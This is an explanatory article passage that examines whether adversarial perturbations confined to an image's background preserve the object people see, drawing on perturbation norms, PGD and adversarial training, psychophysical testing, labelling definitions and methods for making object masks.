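# Which parts of an image an adversarial perturbation can change without changing the object people see

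## Adversarial perturbations, image regions and human judgement

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model err while the correct label stays the same. Most of the research concerns photographs. In the standard illustration, someone shifts the pixel values of a picture of a panda by amounts too small to see, and an image classifier (a program that assigns a label to a picture) outputs "gibbon". The picture still counts as a picture of a panda only because people who look at it still see one. Every example of this kind therefore depends on an assumption about what people see, though hardly anyone disputes that assumption when the changes are invisible.

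Larger changes need an argument, and Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) offered one based on location in *Towards Robustness Against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*. They argue that heavy damage to the background of a photograph leaves the object's identity intact, while equal damage to the object destroys it. They illustrate this with altered photographs of bears, and the argument is intuitively appealing because a bear in front of a ruined forest is still a bear. Testing it requires some vocabulary from computer vision and the psychology of perception.

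### Images, classifiers and the size of a change

A digital image is an array of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each. That makes 150,528 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. A classifier is a function from this array to a label. It computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its answer:

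$$y_p = \arg\max_i h_\theta(x)_i$$

Here $x$ is the image, $\theta$ denotes the trained parameters, and $h_\theta(x)_i$ is the score for class $i$. The input does not mark which pixel values belong to the bear and which to the forest. To treat the two differently, researchers have to supply an object mask, a second array that marks the object's pixels (the object region). The remaining pixels are the background.

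A perturbation $\delta$ is an array of the same shape, which the attacker adds to the image. Its size depends on the norm, the rule for boiling an array down to one number. Take an image of three grey pixels and the perturbation $\delta = (3, 0, -4)$:

- The ℓ0 norm counts the changed pixels: 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, but everyone uses the name.)
- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the vector: $\sqrt{9 + 0 + 16} = 5$.
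- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, whatever its sign: 4.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed under a stated norm. The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make, such as all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The example is allowed under an ℓ∞ budget of 4 but not under a budget of 3. Common ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 of the brightness scale for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes.

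Reordering the three entries changes none of the three norms. The usual budgets likewise do not depend on where in the image the changes fall, which is what Tong and colleagues object to. The norms also make "equal damage" ambiguous. Suppose the object region holds 10,000 values, the background holds 40,000, and an attacker moves every value by 8. The ℓ∞ size is 8 in both regions, but the ℓ2 size is 800 on the object and 1,600 in the background. An experimenter who equalised the ℓ2 size instead would have to change the background values by less. Anyone comparing the two regions has to state which size they held equal.

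Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, describe the belief that adversarial perturbations must be invisible as a common misunderstanding, since the definition requires a mistake by the model and sets no condition on visibility. They also state that they assume their perturbations do not change the true class. That assumption must fail once the perturbation budget is large enough. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and that rectangle has no correct label.

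### Finding a perturbation and training against it

Attackers who know the classifier's parameters usually search with projected gradient descent (PGD). The search needs a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the correct label $y$. PGD then runs as follows for an ℓ∞ budget:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction, up or down, in which each pixel raises the loss.
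3. Move every pixel by a small step α in that direction.
4. Project: pull any pixel that has gone over budget back to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the projection onto the allowed set $\mathcal S$ around $x$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

The name includes "descent" because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative. With a budget of 8 and a step of 2, a pixel whose original value is 100 might start at 103, then move to 105 and 107. The next step would take it to 109, which the projection reduces to 108.

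PGD can miss a stronger perturbation elsewhere in the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses. The researchers took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated, stronger perturbations could exist.

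They also used PGD as a defence. Adversarial training looks for parameters that do well on the worst allowed version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In practice, the attack (the inner maximum) and the training (the outer minimum) alternate. PGD perturbs a batch of training images, then an ordinary training step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed batch. The label $y$ stays fixed throughout, so choosing $\mathcal S$ means assuming that people would still see the same object after any perturbation in it. If an allowed perturbation did turn the cat into something else, adversarial training would push the classifier towards the wrong answer. Mądry and colleagues wanted $\mathcal S$ to capture perceptual similarity, but settled for the ℓ∞ ball and left fuller notions of similarity to later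 research.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack or threat model. It depends a good deal on the attack. In 2017 the CIFAR-10 classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained at a budget of 8/255 classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty. Each accuracy under attack is an upper bound on accuracy under the threat model, since a stronger attack may cause errors on images that a weaker one did not.

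Researchers now mostly report results under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a fixed set of four attacks, two of them refinements of PGD, that became popular because so many earlier evaluations had measured robustness badly. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the scores from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier reached 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 93.6% on clean images. The most robust ImageNet classifier reached 62.12% under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 78.80% on clean images, compared with 91.0% on clean images for the best classifier without adversarial training. Both of the most robust classifiers date from 2024, the newest year on the leaderboard. All of these scores come from threat models that set the same limit for every pixel, so they don't show how the classifiers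 would perform against an attacker allowed to change the background more.

### How researchers test observers

Recognition is whether people still give the object the same label, and detection is whether they can tell that someone has altered the picture. People can detect a change and still recognize the object. For example, coarse noise over a photograph of a cat is easy to see, but people can still easily tell that the animal is a cat.

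Studies usually test recognition with a forced-choice task, in which the observer must pick a label for an image from a fixed list. Elsayed and colleagues offered two labels, such as cat and dog, while *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted images, offered sixteen. Guessing alone would score 50% with two labels and about 6% with sixteen. A short list can also hide the fact that an object has become unrecognizable, since someone who sees only a furry smear will still choose "cat" over "truck". *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) adds a "Cannot tell" button to its ten labels to avoid counting lucky guesses as recognition.

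How long people see an image affects how their answers should be interpreted. Elsayed and colleagues showed each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns of 20 milliseconds each. At that speed people make mistakes even on clean images, so a perturbation's small effect becomes measurable, and the brain has little time for the feedback processing that most image classifiers lack. LAION-C allowed 2.5 seconds, and other experiments set no limit. The claim about backgrounds is most naturally read as being about people with time to look, so mistakes at 63 milliseconds would not refute it. Elsayed and colleagues kept their perturbations small enough that, in their judgement, a viewer without a time limit would still name the original class.

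A single budget gives a single score, and the interesting thing is usually how the score changes with the budget. The psychometric function is the curve that relates an observer's performance to some physical quantity of the stimulus, in the definition of Wichmann and Hill (2001), in *The psychometric function*. An eye-testing study, *Repeatability of Foveal Sensitivity Measured Using Adaptive Optics Microperimetry*, fits it in a common form:

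$$P(x) = \gamma + \frac{1-\gamma-\lambda}{1+e^{-\beta(x-\alpha)}}$$

Here $x$ is the strength of the stimulus and $\gamma$ is the floor, which in forced choice is the guessing rate. The lapse rate $\lambda$ covers mistakes that have nothing to do with the stimulus, such as a slip of the finger. The threshold $\alpha$ places the curve along the axis, and $\beta$ sets its steepness. (In this formula α is not the step size of PGD; the two fields chose the same letter.)

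*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) provides two points on such a curve. Volunteers tried to identify the perturbed face photograph in a task with three options. They were right 35% of the time at a budget of 4/255, which is close to chance, and 60.8% of the time at 8/255. The second score is about 41% of the way from chance to a perfect score, so the threshold is a little above 8/255 if nobody lapsed. Two points are weak evidence for a curve. Psychophysicists prefer many trials from each observer, so *Probing Human-Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images* (2026) recruited only 20 people for its duck-or-rabbit pictures and gave each of them 300 trials.

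The recognition curve falls from near-perfect naming to guessing as the perturbation grows. The claim about regions predicts two such curves, with the one for object changes falling at a smaller perturbation budget than the one for background changes. An experiment that tests only one budget could miss this difference if the budget were so small that people named everything correctly in both conditions.

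Detection tasks have a complication of their own. Asked whether an image has been altered, a suspicious observer says yes more often than a trusting one, whatever their eyesight. Signal detection theory separates the two with a sensitivity measure called d′ ("d-prime"), for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas and the methods of computing them. The hit rate $H$ is the share of altered images that the observer calls altered. The false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of clean images that the observer also calls altered. Then

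$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, with $z(0.5) = 0$. WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics tutorial, works through an observer with a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30. The two positions are 1.282 and −0.524, so d′ is 1.81. This observer is right 80% of the time if half of the images are altered. A more cautious observer with a hit rate of 0.50 and a false-alarm rate of 0.035 has the same d′ and is right only 73% of the time. A d′ of zero means that the observer cannot tell the two kinds of image apart at all.

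The share of perturbed images that people flag does not by itself show how visible a perturbation is. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks models that take both images and text, showed people 25 perturbed and 25 clean images and asked them to label each one. At a perturbation budget of 16, they flagged 42% of the perturbed images, which the paper counts as 58% passing the human check. If people also flagged 42% of the clean images, d′, which measures how well they could tell the two apart, is zero. If they flagged only 10% of the clean images, d′ is about 1.08, which means the perturbation was fairly easy to see but people were reluctant to flag it.

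### One claim about people, one about classifiers

Tong and colleagues' claim about bears and forests is about people. It is a problem for computer vision only if classifiers also change their answers when the background changes. If a classifier's answer does not change, there is no attack, and if it changes but people no longer see the same object, the new answer may not be a mistake. How people see the altered picture and how classifiers respond to it have to be tested separately, because neither result can establish the other.

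A robust classifier can be a poor substitute for human observers, even though images optimised to steer adversarially trained classifiers also tend to steer people's judgements. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which drew conflicting labels from two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels with no time limit. The four classifiers in the study matched individual choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants matched them between 85.0% and 86.8% of the time.

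The two classifiers disagree on every picture by design, so each human choice agrees with exactly one of them and the average has to be about 50%. This makes the classifiers' figures weaker evidence against them than they look. One of the four could still have agreed with people more often than the others, but none did by any real margin. A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues did not perturb photographs or separate objects from backgrounds, so their result does not bear directly on the claim about regions. But the 14-point gap between robust classifiers and people is a good reason to test that claim with human participants.

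## What counts as preserving an object's identity

An altered photograph can be tested for more than recognition and detection. Papers on adversarial perturbations often fail to distinguish four properties of a change, and the claim about bears and forests depends on which property it refers to.

### Four properties that are easy to mix up

A change to an image preserves an object's identity if people still recognise the object. It is unnoticeable if people cannot detect it even when they compare the image with the original, and unsuspicious if they may see it but do not take it for tampering. It preserves the meaning of the whole scene if they would still describe the picture, including the setting and the other objects, in the same way.

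An unnoticeable change has the other three properties as well, since someone who cannot tell two pictures apart has no reason to suspect one of them or to describe it differently. Preserving the whole scene also implies preserving the object, because the object is part of the scene. No other implication holds, as the examples below show. (The entries are what one would expect of an ordinary viewer, not measurements.)

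| Change | Unnoticeable | Unsuspicious | Object kept | Whole scene kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible noise over a panda | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A white curtain behind a person turned green | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Visible noise over everything, with every object still recognisable | no | no | yes | yes |
| Noise that buries the forest behind a bear | no | no | yes | no |
| The dog on a beach neatly replaced by a cat | no | yes | no | no |

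Tong and colleagues treat imperceptibility as sufficient but not necessary for a change to be unsuspicious, and acknowledge that no universal notion of "unsuspicious" exists. They are less careful about the difference between object and scene. They argue that corrupting the object breaks its meaning, while corrupting the background in the same way preserves the meaning of the whole scene. Their bear images support only the weaker claim that the object stays recognisable, because someone can recognise a bear in front of a corrupted forest without being able to tell that the background was a forest.

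In *ColorFool*, Shamsabadi, Sanchez-Matilla and Cavallaro confuse unnoticeable changes with unsuspicious ones. They want the changes made by their recolouring attack to be "unnoticeable", by which they mean that the objects keep their apparent shape and arrangement and the colours look natural. The green curtain meets that standard, yet anyone holding the original would spot the change at once. Their definition describes an unsuspicious change that also preserves the objects.

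People who cannot see the original image can only judge whether a picture looks edited. An untouched photograph of a different animal would not look edited, so *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example with one condition for the label and another for whether the image looks edited. In its study, 346 people rated real and attacked images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). To pass, an attack's images had to score within 0.2 points of the real ones. All six attacks failed, and even the least visible scored 1.1 points below the real images.

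The participants rated how modified each picture looked, so their ratings don't show what object they saw in it. One attack, called ACA, uses an image generator to redraw the picture, and Fazlija and colleagues describe the results as entirely new images that only vaguely resemble the originals. Participants still found them more realistic than the output of three of the other five attacks. An attack could therefore score well on this scale even if it changed the object people see.

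### What attackers need to preserve

Which of these properties matters in practice depends on the attacker. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sorted attackers by what limits them and looked for a realistic case of each:

- An indistinguishable change must be undetectable even next to the original. They found no real product or system where an attacker would need this.
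- A content-preserving change can be as visible as the attacker likes. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past an automatic copyright filter, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping or a thick border.
- A non-suspicious input must look real to a human bystander, as when a banned visitor in disguise walks past both a face-recognition camera and a guard.
- A content-constrained input must deliver some payload, such as the advertisement in a spam image. It has no original to resemble.
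- An unconstrained input can be anything. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone does not care what the phone's camera sees.

Many of these attackers would benefit from making their changes invisible, but they would still attack if they couldn't. Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about the stop signs that many papers use as motivation. An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

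The claim about backgrounds fits the content-preserving attacker best, and Gilmer and colleagues tested a version of it two years before the bear example. They attacked Mądry and colleagues' classifier for MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The classifier was then the strongest defence on MNIST. The attack could change any pixel more than two steps from the digit's ink, by any amount. The classifier's robust accuracy was 0%, which Gilmer and colleagues say is unsurprising because the changes were far larger than any used in its training. The claim that the digit survives rests on how they built the attack, and it is easy to believe for a digit with a clear margin around it.

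Preserving an image's content is stricter than preserving its class label. Someone who posts a compromising photograph needs it to show a particular victim, whereas the label "person" would fit anybody. Swapping one bear for another likewise leaves the label "bear" correct. In the claim about regions, "identity" has to mean the object's class, since the classifier outputs only a class.

### A definition that needs a labeller

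Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, state the definition with a true labelling function $h^*$, which assigns the correct label to every image in some domain. A perturbation $\delta$ that stays within the domain is adversarial for a classifier $h$ at the image $x$ only if

$$h^*(x+\delta) = h^*(x) \quad\text{and}\quad h(x+\delta) \neq h^*(x+\delta)$$

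Suppose that people and the classifier both call the original picture a bear. After the change, there are several possibilities:

- People say "bear" and the classifier says "dog". The perturbation is adversarial.
- People say "dog" and so does the classifier. Its answer changed, and rightly so.
- People say "dog" and the classifier says "bear". It is wrong because its answer did not change.
- People say "dog" and the classifier says "truck". It is wrong, but the perturbation is not adversarial under this definition, because the true label changed too.

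Under the definition, if the classifier already gets an image wrong, changing nothing counts as an adversarial perturbation. Fazlija and colleagues rule this out by considering only images that the classifier originally got right.

Robust accuracy, as researchers normally compute it, does not follow the definition. It is the probability that the classifier returns the original label for every allowed perturbation:

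$$\mathrm{Prob}_x\left[\,h(x+\delta) = h^*(x)\ \text{ for all } \delta \in \mathcal S\,\right]$$

A score that measures correctness would need $h^*(x+\delta)$ on the right-hand side. This matches the usual right-hand side only if no allowed perturbation changes the true label. As Muthukumar and colleagues point out, the usual score measures stability, and a classifier can be stable where its prediction should change.

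They illustrate this with a photograph of a rose hip and four changes, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255. Random noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation leave a recognisable rose hip, while the fourth change turns the picture into another class. A budget large enough to admit the blur also admits the fourth change, and a smaller budget excludes both. (They go on to propose a measure called projected displacement, which gives more weight to changes that point towards other classes.)

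The rose hip is also a problem for the second half of the claim about regions, that large changes to the object make it unrecognisable. All four changes cover the object, and three of them leave it recognisable. Their sizes are not fully comparable, because ℓ∞ measures only the largest change to any pixel, and blur may change most pixels much less than an attack that uses the whole budget everywhere. Still, the kind of change clearly matters, as well as its size and location.

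### Who supplies the true label

To use $h^*$, somebody has to provide its values. Most papers, like adversarial training, keep the original label for every image within the budget. Gilmer and colleagues describe the budget as a way of propagating labels from labelled images to nearby ones. This makes evaluation easy, but the choice of budget is often poorly justified. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers, 27 of which measured attacks with pixel norms. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason. Pixel norms need justification because they can mislead in both directions. A slight rotation is almost invisible but has a large norm, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes, while removing a few important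 edges can change what people see even though the norm is small.

Giving the perturbed image its original label would make a test of the claim about regions circular, because the test is meant to determine whether that label still applies.

One observer's judgment of what an image shows is only slightly better than no human judgment. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which one of the researchers edited images of digits by hand until, in that person's view, they showed a different digit. When the edits were limited to 0.4 of the brightness range, at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a new digit for 88% of the images. When the limit was 0.3, they did so for only 26%. Some of those failures may be images that the researcher could not change enough within the limit. Even so,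 a person who has just turned a 3 into a 5 is a poor judge of whether others will see the 5.

When several people label an image, whether its identity counts as preserved can depend on how their answers are combined. Fazlija and colleagues take the most common label. Under that rule, an image that 95 out of 100 people call a bear would keep its identity if, after the change, 40 said "bear", 35 said "dog" and 25 said "wolf", even though most people would no longer see a bear. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% agreement on a new label before they counted a change as successful, then used the most common answer when they scored the classifiers. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, set a stricter rule for a proposed contest in which classifiers must tell birds from bicycles. They kept only images that every judge found obvious, and an attack would count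 only if the judges were also unanimous about the altered image.

A strict rule makes errors easier to establish but leaves more images without a label. Tramèr and colleagues put images that people cannot label in a "garbage class", written ⊥. An object that disappears under noise usually ends up in this class rather than becoming a different object. For example, when Tong and colleagues added noise to the bears in a picture, the picture became ambiguous but did not show a different animal. A classifier that changes its answer on such an image has made no clear mistake, although the usual robust accuracy counts the change as an error. Confidently keeping the old answer is a different problem, which *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* studies with large, visible perturbations and a human pilot of only five people.

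Experts are the right judges when most people cannot determine the label by looking. Most passers-by cannot tell two similar finches apart, so their vote is weak evidence of whether a perturbation preserved the species. An expert's answer shows whether the evidence for the species survived. The claim about bears and forests, however, concerns what ordinary viewers see, so the sensible $h^*$ for it is a group of ordinary observers who can also answer "cannot tell", with the full distribution of their answers reported.

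### When the object changes and the answer does not

If an image of a bear is changed so that people see a dog but the classifier still labels it a bear, it is an invariance-based adversarial example, because the classifier's label stays the same when the object people see changes. Ordinary adversarial examples are sensitivity-based, meaning that the classifier changes its label although people still see the same object. Tramèr and colleagues argue that training a classifier to resist sensitivity-based examples can make it vulnerable to invariance-based ones.

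Their argument begins with the smallest change that gives an image a new label:

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : h^*(x+\Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\}\}$$

Norms do not match human judgement, because an image with a different label from $x$ can be at least as close to $x$ as one with the same label. In one ImageNet example, an edit with an ℓ2 size of 19 replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. If the pineapple is the nearest image with a different label, no single limit on the size of changes can rule out mistakes. A classifier trained to be stable up to size 19 has to call the pineapple a goldfinch, and one trained only for smaller changes may fail on harmless noise a little above 19.

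A better distance would help, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one that always agrees with the labeller is as hard as solving the classification task. With such a distance, one could classify any image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. The proof covers any distance, so it also applies to a rule with separate budgets for the object and the background. Such a rule may match human judgement better than a single budget does, but it cannot match it in every case.

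To test the argument, the researchers looked for small changes that would turn one digit into another. For each image, their program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and copied part of the difference into the original. Forty evaluators then classified 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. They were almost unanimous on the unaltered images.

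| Attack | Images that at least 70% of evaluators gave the same new label |
|---|---|
| ℓ0, about 26 pixels changed on average when successful | 55% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.4, by hand | 88% |

On the successful ℓ0 images, an undefended classifier gave the same label as people 80% of the time, and the robust classifiers did so between 27% and 58% of the time. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, agreement was 33% for the undefended classifier and 0% for the one adversarially trained for that budget. Each percentage comes from well under 100 images, but the robust classifiers did worse than the undefended one in every comparison.

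The clearest case is a classifier proven to keep its correct answer on at least 87% of the test images under any change within a budget of 0.4. On the automatic examples at that budget, it returned the original label 96% of the time and agreed with people 63% of the time. On the handmade ones, it agreed with people 12% of the time. A program that always repeated the original label would score about the same, since people gave a different label to 37% of the automatic examples and 88% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid, but it guarantees that the label stays the same even when people see a different object and the label should change.

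The problem does not show up in ordinary test scores because MNIST has few images near the border between digits. Tramèr and colleagues note that counting bright pixels is a fairly good way to spot an 8, and this still works after changes of 0.4. Training on shifted and rotated digits made the classifiers agree more with human judgement, though those trained to resist large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

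They chose MNIST because in 2020 it was the only image dataset on which classifiers resisted sizeable perturbations. ImageNet classifiers have improved since, but the standard budget for ImageNet is 4/255. They cite a result that a pattern at 16/255, four times that budget, can make a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print. At the standard budget, the trade-off may hardly matter for photographs, but it matters much more for an attack that is allowed large changes in part of the image.

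### Hard cases for the definition

Images of digits are hard to divide simply into object and background. Tramèr and colleagues turned a 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, removing ink on one side and adding it on the other, where the pixels had been background. For line drawings at least, the empty space next to the object helps determine what the object is.

Something similar can happen in photographs if the perturbation budget is large. An attacker could paint a bicycle into the sky behind a bird. People would still recognize the untouched bird, but the picture would now also show a bicycle, so a classifier that outputs "bicycle" would be correctly labeling something in it. Fazlija and colleagues try to exclude such cases by assuming that the original image has exactly one correct label. Their assumption does not cover the altered image, so an attacker can create the ambiguity they wanted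 to avoid. If most people still answer "bird", the attack meets their label condition. It would count under the contest rules of Brown and colleagues only if every judge still found the picture obviously a bird.

Many photographs contain more than one object that the dataset has a label for. In a picture of a dog with a ball, the ball is background if the recorded label is "dog", so erasing it preserves the object's identity. If the recorded label is "ball", the same change destroys it. Fazlija and colleagues avoided this problem by selecting images with a single ImageNet object. A more general solution is to allow several correct labels. If $H^*(x)$ is the set of all labels that people accept for an image $x$, then a classifier $h$ is wrong on the image with perturbation $\delta$ only if $h(x+\delta) \notin H^*(x+\delta)$. An attack then no longer counts as successful when the classifier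 gives another label that people accept. However, showing that the original object is still there no longer shows that every other answer is an error.

A scene label such as "beach" names the sand and the sea. If the object region means the pixels that belong to the named thing, it covers most of the picture, and the people on the sand become the background. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested their recolouring attack on 60 classes of private places as well as on objects. They never recolour people, keep water, sky and vegetation within natural colours, and allow any colour elsewhere, which protects the parts where odd colours would attract attention. On a beach, this gives the strongest protection to the sunbathers, whom the label does not need, so the parts that must stay the same to avoid suspicion differ from those that must stay the same to keep the label.

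A blurred object that people recognise only from its setting is a counterexample to the claim that background changes preserve an object's identity. A grey smear may look like a car on a road but like nothing in particular on a plain surface. If an attacker replaces the road with a plain surface, $h^*$ changes from "car" to ⊥, even though no pixel of the smear has changed. Datasets that admit only obvious images, such as the bird and bicycle images of Brown and colleagues, exclude these cases, so a test on them would make background changes look safer than they are.

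When labels are fine-grained, some parts of an object can change less than others before its identity changes. If two species of bird differ only in the colour of the bill, repainting a few dozen pixels there changes the species, while heavy noise on the wings does not. A single perturbation budget for the whole object would then allow too much change at the bill and too little on the wings. If the label were just "bird", the same repainting would preserve the object's identity. Whether a change preserves identity therefore depends on the list of labels, which an experimenter has to fix before deciding how much change to allow.

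## Ways of separating the object from the background

Even with a fixed list of labels, we still have to decide which pixels belong to the object. Suppose a photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, shows a small bird on a branch, and only the beak distinguishes the bird from a related species. The bird covers 10,000 pixels, including 150 for the beak. A twig crosses one wing, and the bird's shadow falls on the branch. The available methods of making an object mask disagree about many of these pixels, mostly because they measure different things: where the object is, where people look, what people need to see to recognise it, or what a classifier relied on.

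### Masks that mark the object

The most direct method is to have people draw the outline. For *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022), online workers drew polygons on about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes. The masks cover the whole object and, separately, any of 18 attributes it has, such as a beak, wings or a tail. The imagined bird would have a whole-object mask of 10,000 pixels and an attribute mask of 150.

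The usual score for a mask $A$ against a reference mask $B$ is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

Workers had to average an IoU of at least 0.7 on five trial images to qualify, and they averaged 0.745 on hidden checks during the job. If two masks are the same size, an IoU of 0.745 means that about 15% of each lies outside the other, which is about 22 pixels for the 150-pixel beak. These scores are for attribute masks. Masks of whole objects probably score higher, because an error of a few pixels matters less on a larger shape.

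GrabCut, an older program, asks less of the user, who typically just draws a rectangle around the object. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space*, used it to split photographs before attacking one region at a time. GrabCut builds one statistical model of the object's colours and another of the background's, then looks for the division of the image with the lowest energy:

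$$E = U + V$$

The term $U$ is high when pixels have colours that are unlikely for the side they are assigned to, object or background. The term $V$ is high when the border runs between neighbouring pixels of similar colour instead of along a visible edge. The program updates the colour models from the new division and repeats. It outputs a mask, and a final step can soften the mask's border. The procedure uses no information about what a bird is, so the mask for a brown bird on a brown branch may leave out the feet or include a piece of bark.

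Current programs can start from the object's name. *SAM 3* (2025), a model from Meta, takes a short noun phrase, an example image, or both, and returns a separate mask for every matching object. Its training data cover 4 million concept labels, and Meta reports that it is twice as accurate as existing systems at this task. The two earlier versions relied on prompts such as points and boxes. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) explains that performance now also depends on how well the model matches words to image content. The prompt "bird" could return a second bird in the distance, and a rare species name might return nothing.

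Segmentation models can also be attacked, and *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) is about attacks on the task SAM 3 performs. An experimenter should therefore compute the mask from the clean image. Tong and colleagues use masks to build attacks and train classifiers, but their classifiers don't need a mask to label a new image, so an attacker has no segmentation step to exploit.

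Salient-object detection takes only the photograph as input and outputs a mask of smooth, connected regions covering whatever stands out. In a photograph of a bird, the mask would probably cover the bird. If a bright red feeder hung next to the bird, the mask might cover the feeder instead, because the program has no label identifying the object that matters.

### Where people look and what a classifier used

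*DeepGaze II* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2016) predicts fixations, the points where the eye rests for a moment. It passes the photograph through VGG-19, a network trained to name objects, and then through a few extra layers. Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge trained only the extra layers and left VGG-19 unchanged. The output is a density, with one number per pixel and a sum of 1 over the image.

The model achieved about 87% of the explainable information gain, compared with 56% for its predecessor. Information gain measures how much better a model predicts fixations than a baseline that ignores the picture, and the explainable part is the most a model could be expected to achieve, given how much viewers differ. Although the model predicted gaze well, a gaze map is not an object mask. Fixations largely cluster around objects, as Kümmerer, Theis and Bethge (2014) noted in *Deep Gaze I*, but the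 clusters do not trace the objects' outlines.

Turning the density into two regions requires a cut-off, which Tong and colleagues set halfway between the lowest and highest values in each image. A low cut-off includes sky around the bird's head, while a high one can leave out the tail. Using such a model on attacked images also carries some risk, because its features come from an object classifier and a perturbation might shift the predicted gaze without affecting where people look.

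Grad-CAM produces a model saliency map, an estimate of which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output. It needs the image, the classifier and a class $c$. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, describe how it combines the feature maps $A^k$ of one layer, which are coarse grids that each record where some pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score:

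$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial h_\theta(x)_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad M_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid and $M$ is the finished map. In ResNet-50, a common classifier, the last feature maps have 7 by 7 cells for an image of this size. Each cell corresponds to a block of 1,024 pixels, almost seven times the area of the beak, so the map cannot separate the beak from the sky around it. If the classifier has learned that this species usually sits on branches, the map may highlight the branch. That would be useful for understanding the classifier, but the map would be a bad object mask.

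Formby and colleagues call maps of this kind correlational because they show which features go with a prediction without establishing that those features caused it. A more direct test is to cover part of the image and measure the change in the classifier's confidence. In their method, a second network learns which pixels to keep, and noise with the same mean and spread as the image hides the rest. If the classifier still labels the image correctly, the visible pixels were enough for that prediction.

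### What people need in order to recognise something

Psychologists also hide parts of pictures to find out which parts people use. *Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a technique that covers a picture with a mask that has soft-edged holes, called bubbles, in random places. Over many trials, researchers identify the useful parts of the picture by finding where the holes tend to be when people answer correctly.

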